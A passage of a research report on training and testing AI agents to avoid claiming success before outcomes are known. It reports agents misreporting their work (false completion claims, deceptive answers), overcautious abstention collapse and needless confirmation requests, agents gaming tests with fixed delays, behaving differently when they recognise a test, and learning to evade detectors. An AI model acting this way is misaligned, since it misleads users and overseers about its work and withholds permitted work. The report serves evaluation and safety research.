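The right-hand column is equivalent to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for choosing between answering and abstaining. An agent that abstains gives up all its credit, so only a large penalty can make a fairly confident agent abstain. A much smaller penalty is enough to make it file a pending report, because doing so postpones most of the credit.

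More reliable agents need larger penalties because they have less to learn from the check. With a penalty of 1, an agent that loses 5% by waiting should claim success immediately only if it is more than 95.2% sure.

A trainer can lower the required penalty by letting the agent repair a fault that the check reveals. If that opportunity is worth *v* on average, the required penalty falls by *v*. In the 90% example, waiting would be worthwhile without a penalty if *v* were above 0.45.

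The trainer could also penalise every success claim made before the evidence could exist, even those that prove correct. In the same example, a penalty above *qd*, or 0.045, would then be enough. A program can apply this rule using timestamps, without waiting for the outcome, but somebody has to know when the evidence becomes available.

### What happens near a payoff threshold

Training does not always lead to the choice with the higher expected value. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested a similar threshold by asking models whether a program was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program failed, which a checker could confirm, or it could answer "correct", which was not checked. "Correct" always earned a reward of *b*, while an accepted counterexample earned *r*. If the model's counterexamples succeed with probability *p*, looking for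 one on a buggy program has the higher expected reward when *pr*/*b* is above 1.

The researchers ran this test with two code models and adapted it to logic problems and school mathematics, for a total of seven conditions. In no run that started above 1 did the model end up giving mostly the unchecked answer. Some runs that started slightly below 1 also stayed honest, because the model got better at finding valid evidence before it gave up.

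To test that explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that initially gave the same average reward but ignored whether the evidence was valid. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five runs with the checker stayed honest and two were undecided, while all nine with the lottery collapsed. Rewarding valid evidence can therefore teach a model to check better as well as more often.

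Too large a reward for the honest answer on buggy programs also did harm. At a ratio of 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. An agent rewarded too heavily for reporting faults could start reporting them in sound repairs. These models were small and none had to wait for an outcome, so the exact thresholds may not apply to agents that do.

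### Rewards for admitting failure

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company rewarded GPT-5 for admitting failure on tasks that were wholly or partly impossible. In some coding tasks the model lacked network access or hardware, or the job was too large. In other tasks, tools were switched off or returned errors, or an important part of the request was missing, such as the image a question was about.

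OpenAI then measured how often the model misrepresented what it had done or knew, and compared it with the earlier o3.

| Test | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The fall is large, and in the coding tests it appeared for 10 of 11 kinds of obstacle. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from this reward. The tests also closely resemble the training tasks.

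OpenAI's later work on "confessions" separates the two rewards more fully. After its answer, the model writes a second message about where it fell short, and training scores that message only for honesty, so admitting a shortcut doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. A confession can cover only what the model knows when writing it. At noon, the billing agent could confess that it had not tested duplicate invoice numbers, but it could not report that night's charges.

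### Rewards for stated confidence

Another approach trains the model to state a probability of success. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked a model for an answer and a confidence *s* between 0 and 1. If *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*Y* − (*s* − *Y*)²

The subtracted term is the *Brier score*, which penalises confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones. Damani and colleagues prove that the model maximises its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. Some other scoring rules lack this property. For example, a logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a model could earn a higher reward by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

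If a model's true probability of success is *p*, stating that probability accurately gives an average reward of *p*². At 50%, this is 0.25, compared with 0 for claiming certainty. At 90%, the averages are 0.81 and 0.80, so an agent that is usually right has little incentive to state its confidence accurately and might need a separate penalty for false success claims.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 questions about supplied paragraphs, with some of the relevant paragraphs removed. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. It was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the confidence reward, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the confidence reward, so ordinary training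 had made confidence less reliable on new material.

Later researchers adapted the method to agents. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) notes that, under the combined reward, a correct answer given with no confidence earns the same as a wrong one. It proposes a reward that scores every correct answer above every wrong one.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) comes closer to the problem of delayed effects. At each step, an agent states how likely the whole task is to succeed, and training scores every forecast against the final outcome. Live training on household tasks in a text-based simulation cut calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing task success.

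Hathidara also trained on recorded attempts in three environments, including a simulated online shop. The agent's ability to rank steps from successful attempts above steps from failed ones rose from near chance (0.5) to between 0.68 and 0.85. However, a simple formula that used only the step number and output length did as well or better in two of the three environments.

Most of the improvement in live training came from recognising difficult tasks at the first step. Telling successful and failed attempts at the same task apart was much harder. In the billing example, an agent trained this way might learn that billing repairs often fail without learning whether its own repair worked. The agent can use a confidence estimate to decide how carefully to check, but it still has to check. The outcomes in this study also arrived within dozens of actions, not after a day of waiting.

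### Reporting everything as pending

An agent can avoid every false success claim by never claiming success. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily training can produce this behaviour. A correct answer earned 1 point, declining to answer earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost points. On 500 questions that the model answered well, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

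Penalties on difficult questions elsewhere in the training data caused the problem by making the model less likely to answer anything. Once it almost never answered, it produced too few answers to learn that some would earn a reward. The usual restraint that keeps a model close to its original behaviour also stopped working. Average reward rose from below zero towards zero throughout, so the training curve looked like progress. When Che and colleagues removed the reward pressure from the difficult questions, the collapse disappeared. A larger model collapsed in the same way and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

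*KARL* (2026) also found an early, irreversible collapse with fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1. *TIAR* (2026) lowers the reward for abstaining as more attempts at a question succeed, from 1 if all fail to 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a similar rule for agents that search for information, and adjusts the reward further when a batch contains too many or too few refusals. In the billing example, a trainer could stop rewarding further delay once the observation window had closed and the result was available.

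Che and colleagues' remedy is to require an answer and a confidence estimate every time, and to decide only after training which answers to withhold. With this method, the share of questions the smaller model answered rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. An agent could likewise attach a probability to each pending report, and the trainer would score that probability when the window closed. The published tests used short factual questions, so they support the method but don't show that it works for pending reports.

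An overly cautious agent can also ask needless questions. OpenAI later expanded its deception tests to check for unnecessary requests for confirmation, after seeing GPT-5.1 Thinking make them.

### Failing to return, or looking too briefly

A pending report has little value if the agent forgets to check the outcome. In the earlier example, if the agent returns to check only half the time and earns nothing otherwise, the penalty for a false claim must rise from 0.45 to about 4.7 to make waiting worthwhile. An untrained agent that rarely returns would therefore gain little by waiting, and training could push it towards immediate claims.

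The harness can start the follow-up turn automatically at first, then gradually leave the scheduling to the agent. An agent that misses its deadline should score lower than one that accurately reports failure. Damani, Hathidara, Che and their colleagues did not test this, because their models never had to remember a later check.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested a comparable way of introducing a difficult reward. On one set of logic problems, models trained from the start at a ratio of 0.92 gave the honest answer only 20% to 47% of the time after 160 steps. When the researchers first trained the model to produce valid evidence and then used the same rewards, it ended at 78% to 82%. A trainer could similarly keep the penalty for waiting close to zero until the agent reliably returns, then raise it to its normal level.

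If the agent chooses its own observation window and the trainer accepts the result, the agent gets the most reward by choosing a short window, even though its work is no better. Suppose one repair in ten is faulty and the fault takes six hours on average to appear. After one hour, 98.5% of all repairs still look successful, compared with 90.5% after 18 hours.

The trainer can prevent this by watching for longer than the agent and applying the penalty to faults that appear later. If the agent's window reveals a share *F* of faults, waiting gives the agent a higher expected score when the penalty *c* exceeds *qd*/[(1 − *q*)*F*]. In the example, the penalty must exceed about 2.9 for a one-hour window, because it reveals few faults, but only about 0.47 for an 18-hour window. Incident-Arena already keeps the window outside the agent's control, though only to grade agents, not to train them.

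### Cautious wording without a check

An agent could also learn to write "not yet confirmed" in every report without planning to confirm anything. A grader that looks only for careful language would reward this habit. The grader therefore has to check the report against a record of what the agent did.

Ghosh (2026) built such a check for test results in *Signed RL Environments*. In one task, the agent writes part of a software library, runs its tests, and states whether the last run on the final code passed. One of the 17 tests contradicts the library's own rules, so every correct solution fails it, and the truthful report is "failed". A program outside the agent's reach records each command and its result. If no recorded run matches the report, the agent earns no reward, even if its code is correct.

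Ghosh tested the task's grader with two honest solutions, which had to score 1, and 22 scripted cheats, which had to score 0. The published results are evaluations of Claude models in these environments, so they do not show what a model would learn from training on the reward. For a pending report, the record would need to include the scheduled check and, later, the query that the agent ran. This would expose a check that never happened, but not a query that searched for the wrong error, because that query would still match its record.

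A language model could judge claims that no simple program can check. Yang and colleagues built a detector that scored 93% on a combined measure of accuracy for faithful and unfaithful reports. They warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it, and they have not tested whether such training improves reports. In the mathematical model in *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026), penalties for detected cheating can favour concealment, but rewarding honest reports of impossible tasks, with spot checks, can make concealment less attractive.

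### From impossible tasks to unknown outcomes

On an impossible task, the agent usually has to admit only what it can already see, such as a missing image or a tool's error. When a repair takes time to show its effect, the agent has to recognise that the evidence does not exist yet, arrange a check and return for the result. Learning to admit visible failures could even teach an agent to treat a session without errors as a success.

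Some forms of honesty carry over to new situations. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit simple mistakes and found that they also became more honest about hidden objectives in very different settings. However, those objectives came from instructions in the prompt, and the incentive to conceal them may have been weak. Damani and colleagues also measured better confidence estimates on new questions, which is encouraging because an agent needs a sense of its own uncertainty to say "I don't know yet."

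The evidence from OpenAI is less encouraging. GPT-5 improved greatly on tests similar to its training tasks, but it recognised only 53% of the questions in AbstentionBench, a wider set that a model should decline to answer, compared with 44% for o3. The misleading file reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models are also discouraging, but less directly relevant, because those models could have opened the files they skipped.

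An experiment on this question would also need a control group with ordinary training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) trained models on several datasets meant to make them honest and, for comparison, on general chat responses. Training on the chat responses also produced high honesty scores, so an improvement after honesty training does not prove that the honesty examples caused it.

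Training directly on delayed effects would avoid relying on carry-over. Bottman and Oblomkov paired each correct program with a faulty one that differed in a single place, so a model had to examine the code to tell them apart. A trainer could similarly pair a sound billing repair with one that passes the same tests but charges somebody twice that night. Before then, the correct report would be the same for both, and only an agent that checked again the next morning could tell which repair had worked.

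## Designing a test of whether an agent waits

Incident-Arena and InfraBench remove the agent before their later checks, so they can't show whether an agent would withhold its claim, return in time and correct itself if given the chance.

Other tests cover part of this. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks in which an agent watches a copy of a familiar kind of website, such as an inbox or a page of share prices, and tells the user when a certain event happens. The agent has to wait, but it hasn't changed anything, so it has no passing build to mistake for the outcome. In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an agent looks after a live service while about sixty faults arrive over an hour, and it is restarted every 120 seconds with the files it saved earlier. The agent could correct an earlier report after a restart, but the test credits repairs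 based on the state of the system, regardless of what the agent reported.

Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, studied agents' claims of success. They asked agents to copy a file to another site of a shared storage service, where an accepted request can take many seconds to have any effect. A separate program checked every three seconds to see whether the whole file arrived within 30 seconds. In 23 of 56 runs without a planted fault, the whole file did not arrive in that time, but the agents reported 21 of those 23 transfers as complete. In 20 of those 21 runs, the agent had looked at something before reporting, such as a message that the service had accepted the transfer.

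The researchers then told the agents the exact target and deadline, and instructed them to keep checking until the copy arrived or the deadline passed. Missed deadlines fell from 23 of 56 runs to 8, but the agents still reported 6 of the 8 as complete. In other runs, the program held back every report until it had seen the copy arrive, and later observations contradicted none of the 109 reports it accepted for this task. Those runs show that a program can enforce waiting, but they don't show that an agent would wait on its own.

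### What the agent needs

A fuller test could combine parts of these studies. In each episode, the agent receives a copy of a billing system and a finished repair, deploys the repair, and tells the user whether it works. The tester supplies the repair to control whether it fails later, which would be hard if the agent wrote its own.

The agent can file the three reports described for training (success, failure and pending) and correct them later. The harness should schedule the agent's return automatically in some episodes and leave the scheduling to the agent in others, because agents can fail only at that step. In the smart-home tasks of *Words to World* (2026), the Hermes agent sometimes didn't set up the future actions that a task required. Claude Code with Opus 5 met every timing requirement in 10 of 15 tasks, and Codex did so in 8.

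The agent also needs a clock because, as *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out, a model observes only tokens. Most models look up the time when they can see it is missing. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), four models resumed old conversations and called a clock tool in 93.5% of replies when the user's message omitted the date, compared with 17.9% when it included the date. A fifth model called the clock only once in 42 replies without a date. If the tester puts the time in every message, a badly timed check is less likely to mean that the agent never looked at the clock. Knowing the time doesn't guarantee good timing. *AgentTime* (2026) notes that agents keep failing even with timestamps.

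### Faults, controls and the grader

Some of the repairs contain a fault that appears only later. Tian and colleagues create suitable faults by writing plausible code changes that pass the service's own unit tests but contain a defect. They keep a fault only after confirming that it causes the intended failure and that the system recovers when they remove it. A hidden schedule, generated from a random seed, sets when each fault begins.

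Random timing can make the test unfair if the agent has no means of working out how long to watch. *CoworkerBench* (2026) sets out five conditions for counting a failed check against an agent:

- The agent could have known what was expected.
- It could have done it.
- The check separates the right behaviour from the wrong one.
- The episode actually put the agent in the situation.
- The record can settle the question.

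For the billing system, the first condition requires that the agent can find the job's timetable or a history of past incidents. The fourth condition matters if an agent spots the planted fault in the code and removes it before deployment. That is good work, but the episode no longer tests whether the agent waits, so the tester should count it separately.

As in training, each faulty repair needs to be paired with a working repair with the same early signals. Otherwise, an agent could score perfectly by always predicting failure. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, the two benchmarks that re-check repairs after a wait or restart have no cases in which the right action is to change nothing. Maldaner and colleagues do include 20 tasks in which the awaited event never happens.

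The test should also include correct repairs that appear to fail at first. In 37 of the 56 storage runs without a planted fault, the file arrived, but only after the first ten seconds. An agent that checked at ten seconds and reported failure would have been wrong in all 37.

A program outside the agent's session then determines what happened. It has read-only access to the charges, never shows its readings to the agent, and watches for the same period whatever the agent reports. Separating the program from the agent requires care when the agent returns, because it has more chances to find traces of the grading. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) describes running a verifier every 30 minutes during three-hour tasks. Its developers found that hidden grading data could leak from one phase to the next, and they separated the verifier from the agent's running processes.

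The planted fault must also stay in place until the grader has finished. SRE-Marathon counts only repairs made before the fault disappears by itself, which happens after 4 to 12 minutes. In a test of waiting, an agent that returned late would see a healthy reading if the fault had disappeared by itself.

### Simulated time

Testing whether an agent waits for a nightly job takes all night in real time. *ARE* (2025), a paper from Meta, describes a way to shorten this. It introduces Agents Research Environments, a platform where simulated apps keep changing while the agent works. The agent has tools to read the current time, wait for a set period, or wait for the next notification. When it calls one of the waiting tools, the simulator stops running at normal speed and jumps from one scheduled event to the next.

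Suppose that at noon the agent asks to wait until 09:00 the next day. The simulator can run those 21 hours in seconds or minutes of real time. It moves to the next event in its queue, perhaps a payment at 12:10, and updates the accounts. It then runs the billing job at 02:00, records any double charges, and returns control to the agent with the clock at 09:00.

In Meta's simulated phone, the clock stops while the agent waits for the user to reply to a report. A pending report would therefore freeze the system just as the observation window began, so the tester would have to change this rule and let the queue run until the scheduled return.

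*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Meta built using the platform. The benchmark includes 160 scenarios about timing. In one, the agent messages the user's colleagues to ask who will order a cab, and orders one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. The action counts only if it falls within a tolerance window around the right time.

The clock keeps running while the model thinks, which greatly lowered the scores of 2025 models. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort passed 0% of these scenarios and Claude 4 Sonnet passed 8.1%. When the researchers stopped counting thinking time, the rates rose to 34.4% and 26.7%, so many of the failures came from slow replies rather than poor judgement about when to act. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates robot tasks in which every reply takes a fixed eight seconds, however busy the model's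 servers are. Thinking time would hardly matter in a test with an overnight wait.

The Gaia2 scenarios last at most five minutes, and the instructions often state how long to wait. The scenarios therefore test whether an agent can follow a set schedule, but seldom whether it can decide the wait for itself.

Acceleration works because the simulated apps are simple programs whose state can jump forward. Real software is harder to speed up. Incident-Arena runs real databases under continuous traffic, and skipping six hours would also skip the requests that slowly fill the memory. Sending those requests faster would change the load, which might cause a different fault. Maldaner and colleagues point out that web browsers rely on the system clock to check security certificates, pace page updates and display phrases such as "posted 5 minutes ago", so every component would need to use the same simulated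 clock.

A simulated overnight wait leaves out the accidents that make agents miss a scheduled check, such as a closed laptop or an expired task, unless someone scripts them. The tester could use simulated time for most episodes and run a smaller set in real time to see whether the results agree.

### What to measure

The test needs several measures because an agent can do well on one by doing badly on another.

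| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Premature claims | Episodes with a premature success claim, as a share of all episodes |
| Correct claims | Final reports that match the grader's verdict, counted separately for sound and faulty repairs |
| Needless delay | Time from when the evidence was sufficient to the agent's final report |
| Missed returns | Pending reports with no check at the promised time, as a share of all pending reports |
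| Corrections after a late failure | Episodes in which the agent reported the fault after it appeared, as a share of episodes with a late fault |

The last measure applies even to an agent that waited properly, because a fault may appear after the agent has waited a reasonable time and claimed success. The harness can then deliver a customer's complaint, and the grader can record whether the agent withdraws its claim or explains the complaint away.

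A test should count missing reports separately. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' claims with actual outcomes on 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The agent ends each attempt by stating whether it succeeded, and a hidden verifier checks the objects. An *overclaim* is a claim of success on a failed attempt, and an *underclaim* is a claim of failure on a successful one. Underclaims were rare, and overclaims were much more common. GPT-6 Astra underclaimed on 1 of 55 successful attempts, and Claude Opus 5 did so on 0 of 37 in the benchmark's own harness and 1 of 34 in Claude Code.

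| Failed attempts | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | Claude Opus 5, benchmark's harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Overclaims | 3 (15.0%) | 13 (34.2%) | 11 (26.8%) |
| No claim | 3 (15.0%) | 11 (28.9%) | 18 (43.9%) |
| Overclaims as a share of failures with a claim | 18% | 48% | 48% |

Among the failed attempts where Opus 5 made a claim, it overclaimed at the same rate in both harnesses. It looks more honest in Claude Code in the second row alone because it ran out of time or tool calls more often there before it could make any claim.

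A tester also has to separate an agent that looked too soon from one that looked at the right time and misread the result. In RUIBench, Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes and Codex in 70.9%. Bai and colleagues gave a model with no memory of the episode only the last camera images the agent had received, and it recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Claude Code had made 69.7% of its false claims without looking again after acting, and Codex 92.1%.

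The grader should save every reading the agent receives, because waiting would not have helped an agent that had already seen evidence of the failure. If the agent returns at 09:00, retrieves a list that contains a double charge and reports success, the grader should record a wrong claim but not a premature one.

Both robot studies tested GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, but it falsely claimed success in 15.0% of its failures in one study and 70.9% in the other. The cause is uncertain because the studies used different tasks and different reporting tools. Lyu and colleagues require the agent to report either success or failure, while Bai and colleagues let it declare completion or give up. An agent may be more willing to report a failure than to give up, which a tester could check by varying the wording of the report options.

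### One hundred episodes

Suppose a test has 100 episodes, and every repair passes its early checks. In 30 episodes, a fault appears at a random time before 09:00 the next day. The agent can work out from the system's documents that 09:00 is late enough to check. The table compares three imaginary agents: one always claims success at once, another always reports that the outcome is pending, and the third checks at 09:00 and reports what it finds.

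| Result | Claims at once | Always pending | Checks at 09:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature claims | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Correct final reports on sound repairs | 70 of 70 | 0 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Correct final reports on faulty repairs | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Episodes never resolved | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Accuracy if "pending" counts as wrong | 70% | 0% | 100% |
| Accuracy if "pending" counts as harmless | 70% | 100% | 100% |

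The agent that claims success immediately scores 70% without checking any outcomes, because 70 of the repairs happen to be sound. The agent that always reports "pending" scores either 0% or 100%, depending on how the test is scored. It may also avoid missing any returns by coming back each morning and postponing its verdict by another day. The problem shows up only in the delay and the number of unresolved episodes.

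Accuracy also depends on how common the faults are. A fourth agent might work like the third but miss one return in ten and leave those episodes unresolved. It would resolve 90 of the 100 episodes correctly. If only 5 repairs were faulty instead of 30, the agent that claims at once would reach 95% and appear better than the fourth, although it would still miss every fault.

A weighted score has the same weakness. The scheme described for training deducts 5% for waiting and nothing for false claims, so the agent that claims success at once earns 70 points and the one that checks at 09:00 earns 66.5. The order reverses if the penalty for each false claim is more than about 0.12 points. A tester who wants a single score should publish the separate counts beside it.

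### Agents that learn the test

If every fault appears within three minutes, an agent can learn to wait three minutes without understanding why. Maldaner and colleagues describe an agent that exploits their ten-minute limit by always declaring, after nine and a half minutes, that the event has happened. It would react slowly but pass every task that only requires watching. The 20 tasks without an event are meant to discourage this strategy, which fails all of them.

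They choose the time of each event evenly between 10 and 600 seconds, so an agent can still learn the end point. A fault that appears at a constant rate has no end point, because after any quiet period it is as likely to appear in the next minute as it was at the start. But even an ideal agent will then make some mistakes. If faults take six hours on average to appear and the agent watches for 18, about 5% of them will appear later, or one or two of the 30. The tester should compare agents with that ideal result rather than with a perfect score.

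Varying the timetable is a more direct check. The tester can run the same episode with an hourly, a nightly and a weekly billing job, changing only the documents and the schedule. An agent that has understood the task will return after about an hour, a day and a week, respectively. If it always returns after a day, it has probably learned a fixed delay.

Agents may also recognise when they are being tested and wait only then. Fu and colleagues cite a finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, could distinguish tests from real use with a score of 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5. To make their own instructions less recognisable, they removed formatting and phrasing typical of AI-written text. Clocks that disagree are another clue, for example if the wake-up message gives the time as 09:00 but the command line still shows 12:04. A jump in simulated time is not a clue by itself.

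No precautions can guarantee that an agent won't notice it is being tested, so it is useful to compare its test results with its ordinary work. If an agent files pending reports in nine test episodes out of ten but hardly ever in similar real deployments, its test score is a poor guide to how it behaves for users.

### The cost of long runs

The cost depends heavily on how the agent waits. Maldaner and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 tasks lasting up to 40 minutes with one of two tools. A "sleep" tool paused the agent for a chosen time. A "wait for" tool checked the page for changes every second and called a model only when it found one. The median cost per task was $4.65 with the "sleep" tool and $0.48 with the "wait for" tool. In the shorter tasks, agents with the "sleep" tool often paused for only five to ten seconds at a time, and each new look at the page used more tokens.

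The results also depended on which tool the agent had. In the 40-minute tasks, it succeeded in 56 of 100 with the sleep tool and 69 of 100 with the other tool. Most of its failures with the sleep tool came from giving up early, and in the shorter tasks it sometimes gave up while acknowledging that the event had not happened. Testers should therefore give models the same tools when comparing them.

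An agent that ends its turn and returns at a set time uses no tokens in between, but the system under test has to keep running. A trial in Incident-Arena uses 4.0 million tokens on average and runs on its own cloud machine. With an 18-hour window, 100 such trials would need at least 1,800 machine-hours, although they could all run on the same day. The grader adds little computation, since the program that Orzechowski and colleagues built used about a third of one processor core to check 100 tasks every three seconds.

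Long runs are hard to avoid because precise results require many faulty episodes. By the rule of three, an agent that catches all 30 late faults could still have a true miss rate of up to about 10%. Lowering that limit to 3% takes about 100 faulty episodes, or more than 300 episodes in total at the same mix of faulty and sound repairs. Simulated time makes that many episodes practical, but the tester still needs some real-time runs to find the faults that the simulation leaves out.
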